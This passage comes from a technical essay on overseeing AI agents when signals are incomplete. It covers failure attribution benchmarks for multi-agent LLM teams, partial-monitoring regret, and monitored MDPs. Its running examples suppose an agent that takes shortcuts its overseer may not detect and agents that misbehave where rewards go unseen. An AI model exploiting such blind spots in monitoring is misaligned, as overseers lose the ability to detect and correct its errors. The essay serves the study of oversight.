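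The paper tests its easy-game method on the earlier problem of routing questions between a weak and a strong model. The experiment used 12,648 yes/no questions, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the weak model and Llama-2-13B as the strong one, both small by current standards. The features included the weak model's uncertainty and a summary of its internal state. Across nine penalties for a wrong answer, the new method had a lower average total loss than an earlier method based on confidence intervals. A version with a more flexible prediction model also did better than a Bayesian method. In a second experiment, with artificial data and a spam-style option to ask for the true label, the method did better than two of the three alternatives and about as well as the third.

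The researchers tuned every method with knowledge of the final losses, which a real overseer wouldn't have, so the experiment shows how the methods compare at their best. They also scored a draft as wrong whenever the two models disagreed, so a draft counted as correct if both models gave the same wrong answer. An overseer that inspects work with a stronger model has the same problem, because it learns only how often the two models agree.

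### Reading who did what

A record of each party's steps can replace an inspection. In the shortcut example, suppose that the overseer can see the partner's edit history and that every shortcut leaves one flaw. Taking the shortcut then reveals whether the partner repaired the flaw. This adds the same two rows to the stack as planting a flaw, but they come from an action that may be the best one, so the game is easy. The overseer still has to take some shortcuts to learn anything, because proper work leaves no flaw for the partner to repair.

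In the blame example, keeping a record is not enough, because someone also has to read it and decide who caused each failure. Researchers call this failure attribution and have tried to automate it for teams of language-model agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the main early benchmark, Who&When. The goal is to name the agent responsible for each failure and the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the job succeed. Of the benchmark's 184 failures, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and average 8.7 steps, while 58 come from a hand-built team and average 51.6.

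The first three methods asked a language model to read the record, either all at once or piece by piece. According to results collected in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the best of them named the right agent in 60% of the failures with shorter records, compared with 29% for a random guess. But all three named the right step in only 16% to 18% of these failures, slightly less often than a random guess at 19%. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that step accuracy in the original study fell from about 15% for records of ten steps to almost zero for records of around a hundred.

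Later methods organize the record before asking a model to judge it. The error-propagation method traces information backward from the final failure, selects up to four suspicious steps and asks a model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) follows the handoffs between agents and shows the model detailed records of only the steps that contributed to the final result. It used fewer tokens than any alternative tested, which matters to an overseer who has to read thousands of records.

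Newer benchmarks contain longer or more complete records. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps and a median of 48 steps after the decisive error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 220 failures and includes each agent's full input, which Who&When leaves out. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses a dedicated network trained on labeled failures instead of prompting a general model, and tests it on the TracerTraj dataset.

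| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short records | best early prompt for naming the agent | 60% | 16% |
| Who&When, short records | error-propagation method with GPT-4o | 67% | 50% |
| Who&When, long records | error-propagation method with GPT-4o | 74% | 33% |
| Who&When, all records | Luo and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 46% |
| 220 complete records | Chen and colleagues, agent searching the record | 66% | 30% |
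| LongRCA Bench | its own method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51% | 24% |
| TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues, trained network | 81% | 63% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable because the teams and conditions differ. Luo and colleagues gave their model the correct answer to each Who&When task, as Chen and colleagues did for the figures above. An overseer often doesn't have that answer. Without it, the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' method fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step. The trained network's high figures depend on having labeled failures to learn from. On the same data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model that only read the record, named the right agent in 54% of cases.

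The 51% on LongRCA Bench is also less impressive than it looks, because always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40% of the time. An attributor that did this would be useless to the overseer in the blame example, since it would give the same answer in both worlds.

Stronger general models have improved on the early results without solving the problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 5 directly on part of Who&When. In the shorter failures, it named the right agent 67% of the time and the right step 51% of the time. In the longer ones, the figures were 82% and 36%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 failures, so each could easily be off by ten points or more. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to find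 the decisive step from the internal activations of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this method found the right step in 48% of the shorter failures, compared with 14% for the best prompt. Some of the errors therefore come from how models produce their answers, and better methods might get more out of the same records.

### How much of the record is visible

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of visibility by hiding parts of their records from the same attributor. The "system description" in the table includes the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the team's design.

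| What the attributor sees | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| No system description | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

With the complete record, the attributor found the right step 76% more often than with outputs alone, though the gain was only 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failures in Who&When and concluded that developers could not reliably assign blame from the outputs in at least 21% of them. A better reader wouldn't help in those cases, because the same outputs can have different causes.

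Letting the attributor restart the job and test its suspicions raised step accuracy from 30% to 33% and agent accuracy from 66% to 67%. These gains are smaller than one might expect from the argument for separate trials. One likely reason is that the attributor tested only suspects it had already picked by reading the record.

The benchmarks also differ on whom to blame. Suppose the agent leaves a flaw in a translation and the partner, whose job is to catch such flaws, misses it. The agent is to blame under the criteria of Who&When and LongRCA Bench, because it made the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues would blame the partner, because the job could still have been saved until the partner missed the flaw. These cases don't affect the choice of whom to correct, but an attributor that always blames the same party for them will make that party look worse than it is.

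### What an imperfect attributor is worth

An attributor that is often wrong about individual failures can still show who causes more of them. Suppose that only the agent or the partner can be at fault, and that the attributor is right with a known probability $q$ whichever it is. If the agent causes a share $a$ of the failures, the attributor blames it for a share

$$n=qa+(1-q)(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{n-(1-q)}{2q-1}.$$

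In the blame example, the hidden shift is $(-1,\,1,\,0)$ and the row for "blames the agent" is $(q,\,1-q,\,0)$. Their dot product is $1-2q$, so the attributor repairs the game unless $q$ is one half. The finite model doesn't allow entries between 0 and 1, but the linear version of the test does.

Dividing by $2q-1$ also magnifies random error. After $F$ failures, the variance of the estimate of $a$ is

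$$\frac{n(1-n)}{F(2q-1)^2}\;\le\;\frac{1}{4F(2q-1)^2}.$$

A perfect attributor's variance is at most $1/(4F)$, so imperfect attribution multiplies the worst-case variance by $1/(2q-1)^2$. The increase is even larger if one party causes most of the failures, because a perfect attributor's verdicts would then hardly vary. The last column of the next table gives the number of failures an overseer needs to decide whether the agent causes 75% or 25% of them, with about a 2.5% chance of error.

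| Attributor is right | Worst-case variance multiplied by | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 | 12 |
| 75% of the time | 4 | 58 |
| 60% of the time | 25 | 380 |
| 50% of the time | no finite factor | no number is enough |

If 40% of jobs fail, an overseer needs about 950 jobs to collect 380 failures. That may be feasible for one with many similar jobs, but not for one who updates the agent every few weeks.

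A small loss of accuracy therefore increases the variance more when accuracy is already low. Between two parties, an attributor that is right 66% of the time multiplies the worst-case variance by about 10, and one that is right 54% of the time multiplies it by 156. Chen and colleagues measured these agent accuracies, the first with complete records and the second with outputs alone. Many of their teams had more than two members, so 54% was further above chance than it would be with two parties. But the calculation suggests that recording what each party received can reduce the data an overseer needs by far more than the 12-point gain in accuracy would imply.

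### When the error rates are unknown

An overseer can do without the exact value of $q$ if the attributor is equally accurate about both parties and right more than half the time. The party it blames more often is then also the one at fault more often. The difficulty comes from unequal error rates. Suppose the attributor blames the agent for half of all failures. Two explanations are possible:

| | Agent's share of failures | Accuracy when the agent is at fault | Accuracy when the partner is at fault | Share blamed on the agent |
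|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world | 75% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Other world | 25% | 80% | 60% | 50% |

The record is the same in both worlds, but the overseer should correct the agent in one and the partner in the other. If 40% of jobs fail, the wrong choice loses 0.2 points per job in either world, so even with the attributor, no method can guarantee a regret below 0.1 per job. Knowing the attributor's overall accuracy, which is what the benchmarks mainly report, wouldn't help, because it is 65% in both worlds.

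Knowing a range for the two rates can be enough. Suppose each lies between 60% and 80%. If the attributor blames the agent for more than 60% of the failures, the agent must have caused most of them. If it blames the agent for less than 40%, the partner must have caused most of them. Between 40% and 60%, either could have caused most of them.

To measure the rates, the overseer can plant faults of known origin in each party's work and see which party the attributor blames. Benchmark designers already create failures this way. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the beginning of a successful job exactly and then inserts an error, producing 12,326 failures with known causes. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses 275 controlled runs of five systems, covering ten types of fault and a fault-free control, and matches faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input. An overseer who plants 100 faults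 in each party's work could estimate each rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

Natural failures are more realistic than planted ones, but it is harder to establish who caused them. When two people independently labeled the same failure for LongRCA Bench, they agreed on the responsible role in 66% of cases and on the exact step in 40%. If their errors were independent, each person was right about the role roughly 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had two experts settle the disagreements, which most overseers couldn't do for every job. An overseer who plants faults knows the cause but has to make the faults equally hard to trace in both parties' work. Otherwise the overseer may mistake a difference between the faults for a difference in how accurately the attributor judges the two parties.

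## Deciding when no further signal can be had

If an overseer cannot plant flaws, replace the partner or find out who did what, the game stays hopeless. The overseer then has to choose a policy without ever learning whether another would have been better. It can still have good reasons for its choice, but they depend on which losses it most wants to avoid and what it is willing to assume.

### A benchmark the player can reach

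Ordinary regret compares the player with someone who knows every outcome. Rustichini's regret compares the player with someone who knows only how often each action produces each signal, and who prepares for the worst outcomes that fit those frequencies. Lattimore defines it in three steps. Let $p$ be the list of outcome frequencies, $\pi$ the probabilities with which the player picks its actions, and $L(\pi,p)$ the resulting average loss. The guaranteed loss of $\pi$ is the highest average loss under any frequencies $q$ that produce the same signals as $p$:

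$$V(\pi,p)=\max_{q\,:\,S_a q=S_a p \text{ for every } a} L(\pi,q).$$

The benchmark is the lowest guaranteed loss, $V_*(p)=\min_\pi V(\pi,p)$. If the environment draws the outcome of round $t$ with frequencies $p_t$, and $\bar p$ is their average over $T$ rounds, Rustichini's regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}V(\pi_t,p_t)\right]-T\,V_*(\bar p).$$

In matching pennies in the dark, every list of frequencies produces the same signals, so the benchmark is 1/2. A player who tosses a fair coin has no Rustichini regret.

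In the six-outcome game, the benchmark depends on what the player sees. Suppose again that only the first outcome and the two ambiguous ones occur.

| Share of rounds with the ambiguous signal | Best guarantee | Average loss it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | always the first action | at most 3.0 |
| 56% | each action half the time | 3.5 |
| 70% | always the second action | at most 3.2 |

A player here still has to learn which row it is in, but not how the ambiguous rounds divide between the fifth and sixth outcomes, which no signal reveals.

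No game is hopeless when regret is measured against Rustichini's benchmark. The proof of linear regret relies on two worlds that look the same to the player but have different best actions. Rustichini's benchmark depends only on the signal frequencies, so two such worlds have the same benchmark and the same best policies. The player can estimate the frequencies by trying every action. If outcomes are random and it spends $m$ rounds on this, it loses on the order of $m$ and its estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt m$. Acting on those estimates in the remaining rounds then loses about $T/\sqrt m$ more than the benchmark. The two losses are equal when $m$ is $T^{2/3}$, so the regret is also of order $T^{2/3}$. Lattimore credits Kwon and Perchet with proving this rate for all finite games in 2017, and notes that no better rate is possible in some games.

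Other finite games have rates that never occur with ordinary regret. Lattimore constructs one with nine actions and eight outcomes in which Rustichini's regret grows roughly like $T^{4/7}$, although the game is hopeless by the ordinary measure. Two unknown quantities, $u$ and $v$, determine which policies are best, and the player can play perfectly if it knows whether either one is positive or negative. Three of the actions reveal $u$ and lose about $|u|+|v|$ more than the best policy. Learning $v$ also requires two actions that are always bad. Over ten million rounds, ignoring constants, the player can proceed as follows:

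1. It tries all the actions for about 10,000 rounds, which loses about 10,000 points and gives $u$ and $v$ to within 0.01.
2. If either is clearly further from zero than that, the player knows its sign and plays perfectly from then on.
3. If not, both are close to zero, so the three actions that reveal $u$ now lose only about 0.01 each. The player uses them for a million rounds, loses another 10,000 points and learns $u$ to within 0.001.
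4. If it still can't tell the sign of $u$, guessing wrong loses at most about 0.001 per round, or 10,000 points in total.

The regret is therefore of order $T^{4/7}$, or 10,000, compared with about 46,000 for $T^{2/3}$. Lattimore conjectures that the possible exponents are 0, 1/2 and the sequence 2/3, 4/7, 8/15 and so on, but has not proved that there are no others.

These better rates come from a lower standard, and the player knows no more than before. In the shortcut example, the lowest loss an overseer can guarantee is 0.3 per round, by always requiring proper work. An overseer who does this has zero Rustichini regret, even if the partner would catch every flaw and the overseer could have avoided losing 300 points over a thousand rounds. Rustichini's regret is useful for judging whether a learning method makes full use of its signals, but not whether those signals are good enough for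 the decision.

### Worst loss and worst regret

An overseer that adopts Rustichini's benchmark also commits itself to minimizing the worst loss, which in a hopeless game can lead to a different policy from minimizing the worst regret. Let $s$ be the share of jobs in which the agent takes the shortcut, with those jobs chosen at random.

| | Partner would catch every flaw | Partner would miss every flaw | Higher of the two |
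|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $0.3(1-s)$ | $0.3+0.7s$ | $0.3+0.7s$ |
| Average regret | $0.3(1-s)$ | $0.7s$ | lowest when the two are equal |

The worst loss is lowest at $s=0$, so an overseer who minimizes it always requires proper work and is guaranteed a loss of 0.3. The two regrets are equal at $s=0.3$, so an overseer who minimizes the worst regret allows the shortcut in 30% of jobs and has a regret of at most 0.21. Partners who miss only some of the flaws don't change either answer, because the extremes are the worst cases. The second overseer's loss can reach 0.51 in every round, which is 0.21 above Rustichini's benchmark, so this overseer's Rustichini regret is linear even though the ordinary regret is the lowest anyone can guarantee.

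Minimizing the worst loss makes sense when a bad round, such as a mistranslated dosage, does irreversible damage. It also limits total harm whatever the partner does. But it ignores how much the overseer might save. The next table changes only the loss from proper work.

| Loss from proper work | Share of shortcuts that minimizes the worst loss | Share that minimizes the worst regret | Highest regret with that share | Highest loss with that share |
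|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.99 |

In the last row, an overseer who minimizes the worst loss gives up a possible saving of 0.9 per job to avoid an extra loss of 0.1. Few people would do that unless they were nearly certain the partner was careless. An overseer who minimizes the worst regret weighs the two possible mistakes against each other, which seems more reasonable when losses are moderate and there are many jobs.

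Regret has its own weakness, because it depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the overseer in the original example gets a third option, which loses 0.9 with a partner who would catch every flaw and nothing with a partner who would miss them all. The lowest possible worst-case regret is now 0.3, and the only way to achieve it is to require proper work every time. The overseer never uses the new option, but adding it reduces the share of shortcuts from 30% to zero. The policy that minimizes the worst-case loss does not change.

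The two criteria also agree if the overseer must choose one policy for all jobs. Proper work then has a worst-case regret of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the shortcut, so both criteria favor proper work. In matching pennies in the dark, both criteria lead to an even split between heads and tails. The best action loses nothing whichever side the opponent shows, so loss equals regret. The same is true in the blame example when every job fails. The two criteria can differ only when the best available action has a higher loss in some worlds than in others.

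### Rewards that some experiment could reveal

Many decisions take several steps, and an early step can affect what the agent can see later. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies which hidden rewards an agent can learn to pursue in such cases. In one example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which metal each ball is made of, but nobody tells it whether it has sorted a ball correctly. It doesn't know at first which metal is heavier, but it can find out by weighing a ball.

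An agent can't learn in this way if two hypotheses predict the same observations and differ only in the rewards. Kosoy therefore requires two situations to have the same reward if they would produce the same observations with the same probabilities whatever the agent did. The reward must also vary continuously, and the reward of a random mixture of two situations must be the corresponding average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that a reward meets these conditions exactly when some experiment is certain to end and its average result equals the reward of the situation in which it began.

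The experiment may be expensive or destructive. Kosoy describes a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box with a shutter. Opening the shutter shows how many paperclips there are but also makes the tools move wildly and ruin the work, so the machine has to keep it closed most of the time. The theorem guaranteeing that an agent can learn such a reward assumes that the experiments have a limited expected duration, that the agent can observe the state of its environment, and that it can't make an irreversible mistake.

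This restriction resembles the observability test. In the shortcut example, the harm from a missed flaw doesn't qualify, since nothing the overseer can do would reveal it.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given the agent's beliefs, does not solve the problem. Kosoy points out that this preserves the expected reward of every policy but not the regret. In matching pennies in the dark, a player who considers heads and tails equally likely expects to lose half a point with either. The player's regret is zero when calculated from these expected losses, but its real regret averages half a point per round if the opponent never changes sides. An overseer who makes a best estimate of a hidden loss and trains an agent on it can similarly mistake the agent's success at minimizing the estimate for evidence that little is going wrong.

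### Agents that never see some of their rewards

In a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, an agent's actions move it between states and earn it rewards. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees each reward or only a blank. The agent may be able to influence the monitor, for instance by switching on a sensor, but doing so can lower its score. Hidden rewards still count towards that score, just as a household robot that spills water does the same harm whether or not its owner is there to see it.

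The agent therefore shouldn't treat a blank as a reward of zero. In an example with three states, A, B and C, the best policy is to alternate between B and C, for a total reward of zero. An agent that reads blanks as zeros can avoid seeing the penalty for returning to A, and it then concludes that alternating between A and B earns 2 points.

Optimism causes a different problem. Many learning methods assume an untried action is excellent until experience shows otherwise, which encourages exploration. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end. The agent can see a coin's value only after pressing a button, which loses it points. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable, takes the nearer one and sees no reward that could correct its estimate, so it does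 the same in every later attempt. To learn, it has to press the button even though it knows that pressing it can't be part of the best policy, just as the spam filter has to ask the user.

The button solves the problem because it makes every reward visible. Other processes have rewards that no action reveals. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, distinguish three cases according to the reward functions that the agent could never tell apart:

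- A process is solvable if some policy is optimal under all of them.
- It is unsolvable if no policy is.
- It is hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of them. This is an extreme case of an unsolvable process.

"Hopeless" has a narrower meaning here than in partial monitoring. Suppose an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to something it will never see, which may be another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The process is unsolvable, because going left is best if the treasure is there and going up is best if the snake is. But it isn't hopeless, because going right is never best. The shortcut example is hopeless in both senses, since any share of shortcuts is optimal for some partner.

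*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) adopts the worst-loss criterion for unsolvable cases. Its minimax-optimal policy is the best policy if we assume that every reward the agent can never see is as low as possible. In the snake example, the agent goes up and takes the gold, so it will never collect the treasure, even if there is one.

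The method works because the hidden rewards can all be at their lowest at once. That can't happen in matching pennies in the dark, since heads and tails never both lose in the same round. An agent that assumed the worst about each separately would expect to lose a point either way, so it would have no reason to prefer tossing a coin. An overseer whose losses are linked in this way needs the calculation from the shortcut and penny examples instead.

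Pessimism also makes exploration harder, because an agent that assumes the worst about a reward may never look for it. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have their algorithm alternate between two kinds of attempts. In some, the agent gets credit only for seeing rewards it hasn't seen before. In the others, it pursues the best policy and treats rewards it has never seen as the lowest possible. The share of exploratory attempts shrinks over time. They prove an upper limit on the number of steps on which the agent is clearly worse than the minimax-optimal policy. This limit is inversely proportional to the lowest probability of seeing a reward that can be seen at all, so it becomes twenty times as high if that probability drops from 100% to 5%.

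Kazemipour and colleagues tested their new algorithm on a small grid with a treasure worth 1 point, gold worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. Some cells also have a reward of −10 that the agent never sees. To monitor the other rewards, the agent presses a button and loses 0.2 points per step while monitoring is on. The new algorithm found the minimax-optimal policy both when monitoring always worked and when it revealed a reward only 5% of the time. The earlier algorithm from *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* kept entering the cells with hidden rewards, because it had started with random estimates of their value and nothing ever corrected them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also have converged if it had started with pessimistic estimates. With the 5% monitor, the new algorithm needed an average of 30% fewer steps when it was given a description of how monitoring worked.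 Across 48 benchmark tasks, it did better than the earlier algorithm in 43 and about equally well in five.

The hidden cells in the grid were bad, so pessimism was right there. If they had contained treasure, the agent would have behaved the same way and scored less than it could have. The policy also depends on the lowest reward the designer considers possible. If the designer had entered −0.01 instead of −10, the agent might have crossed the hidden cells to save time.

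### Extending what the agent has seen

An agent may be able to guess a hidden reward from similar cases it has seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees rewards only in the left half of the room. A neural network learns from these rewards to predict others, and the robot trains on the predictions throughout the room.

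The agent learned to water plants properly in both halves and earned almost as much in the right half as in the left. The task is unsolvable by the formal definition because the plants on the right might have needed different treatment. The network treated similar-looking plants alike, in effect assuming that they needed the same treatment, which was true here.

The researchers then added four cacti to the right half, where watering one loses a point. The cacti looked different from the other plants in the agent's input, but the agent watered them about as often. It had never seen a penalty for watering a cactus, and its training could not produce one. An overseer who looked only at the monitored half would have seen a competent gardener in both experiments.

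Mohammedalamen and Bowling then tried a more cautious method. They trained 500 networks on the same visible rewards, each from a different random start. The networks' predictions are similar for familiar plants but may differ for new ones. The method repeatedly draws ten networks and improves the policy using either the five with the lowest predictions or only the lowest one. In this test the agent saw rewards for ordinary plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants.

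| Times watered per attempt | Ordinary training | Lowest five of ten | Lowest one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary plants, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| The unfamiliar plant watered most | 4.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The cautious agents watered that unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often and still took care of the ordinary ones. The figure of 4.01 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. The method also relies on the networks disagreeing, because if they all make the same mistake about a new case, the lowest prediction will be wrong too. If the unfamiliar plants had needed water, the cautious agents would have watered them too little.

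A translation overseer might similarly extrapolate from clients who can read the original text to clients who can't. This is reasonable if the partner edits both kinds of job the same way. If the partner takes more care when the client can check the result, the overseer will underestimate the flaws in the other jobs and have no signal to correct the estimate.

### Assumptions in place of signals

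Other assumptions can replace a missing signal more openly. The simplest is a prior, which gives each possible world a probability. In the shortcut example, the choice then depends only on the expected share of missed flaws. The earlier overseer, who saw a 10% chance that the partner misses half the flaws and a 90% chance that it misses a tenth of them, expects it to miss 14% and should choose the shortcut. If a second overseer puts the chance of missing half at 60%, the expected share rises to 34%, and that overseer should require proper work.

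These two overseers will go on disagreeing because acceptances don't change the odds, whereas in a learnable game shared evidence would eventually bring them to the same decision. Kosoy objects that choosing whatever is best on average under a prior guarantees nothing for any particular environment and is usually impossible to compute. The computation is easy in a two-action example, but there is still no guarantee.

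The overseer can at least check how much the choice of policy depends on the exact prior. With these two possible partners, the shortcut is better as long as the chance of the careless one is below 50%. An overseer whose estimates range from 5% to 25% doesn't need to settle on a number. One whose estimates range from 40% to 60% has no good basis for choosing either policy, and may prefer to minimize the worst-case loss or regret instead.

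One can also exclude some outcomes or patterns of outcomes. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, show how much this can achieve. In their model, a committee repeatedly hires from one of $K$ groups. It wants the group with the highest true value but sees only a biased rating. The bias arises because members prefer people like themselves, and it changes as each new hire joins the committee.

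Without restrictions on the bias, the problem is a hopeless game. With two groups, the committee may see a rating of zero every time, whether the first group is valuable and the second worthless or the reverse. Any method then has a regret of at least $T/2$ in one of the two cases. Faw and colleagues assume that a group's average rating is its true value multiplied by $f(x)$, where $x$ is the group's share of the committee. The function $f$ may be unknown, but it must be the same for all groups, never decrease as $x$ grows, and change gradually.

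Suppose the true values are 0.6 and 0.4 and the bias is simply $f(x)=x$. If the better group makes up only 20% of the committee, its average rating is 0.12 and the other group's is 0.32. A method that trusts the ratings goes on hiring from the worse group, whose rating rises further. Faw and colleagues prove that a standard bandit algorithm has linear regret in a case of this kind. If each group makes up half of the committee, however, the ratings are 0.30 and 0.20, which is the right order. Their algorithm therefore hires from all remaining groups in turn and drops a group only when its average rating is clearly below the best. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference in true value between group $i$ and the best group, its regret is at most of order

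$$\frac{1}{f\!\left(1/(15K)\right)^{2}}\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}.$$

For fixed values of $\Delta_i$, this grows far more slowly than $T$, even though the committee never sees a true value. The result requires that $T$ be known in advance and be large enough for the initial bias to fade. The first factor can also be large, since with $f(x)=x$ it grows with the square of the number of groups. The paper's lower bound shows that most of this growth is unavoidable, even for a committee that knows the bias exactly. Such a committee could divide each rating by the bias, but for a group with a 5% share this would multiply the variance by 400.

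An overseer who compares versions of an agent by a reviewer's ratings could use the same idea. If the reviewer tends to favor the most familiar style, the overseer can give each version the same number of jobs before comparing them. This requires no new signal, but familiarity has to affect the reviewer's ratings in the same way for every version.

The loss returns if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the committee also undervalues the better group by half, however many of its members it has hired. With equal shares, the average ratings are now 0.15 for the better group and 0.20 for the other, so the algorithm eventually drops the better group for good and has a regret of 0.2 in every later round. At any share of the committee, the average ratings are the same as they would be if the true values were 0.3 and 0.4 and the assumption were correct, so hiring in different proportions would not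 expose the mistake. The algorithm would appear to have correctly found the better group and stopped exploring.

Signals can reveal some mistaken assumptions. If a group's ratings fell as its share of the committee rose, the committee would know that $f$ was not the function it had assumed. Before relying on an assumption, an overseer can list the signal frequencies that would contradict it and check whether any have occurred. It should also work out the loss in cases where the assumption is false but the signals would not contradict it. In the shortcut example, an overseer who assumes that the partner misses at most 20% of flaws will always choose the shortcut. If the partner misses half, the shortcut loses 200 points more than proper work over a thousand rounds, and the client still accepts every translation.
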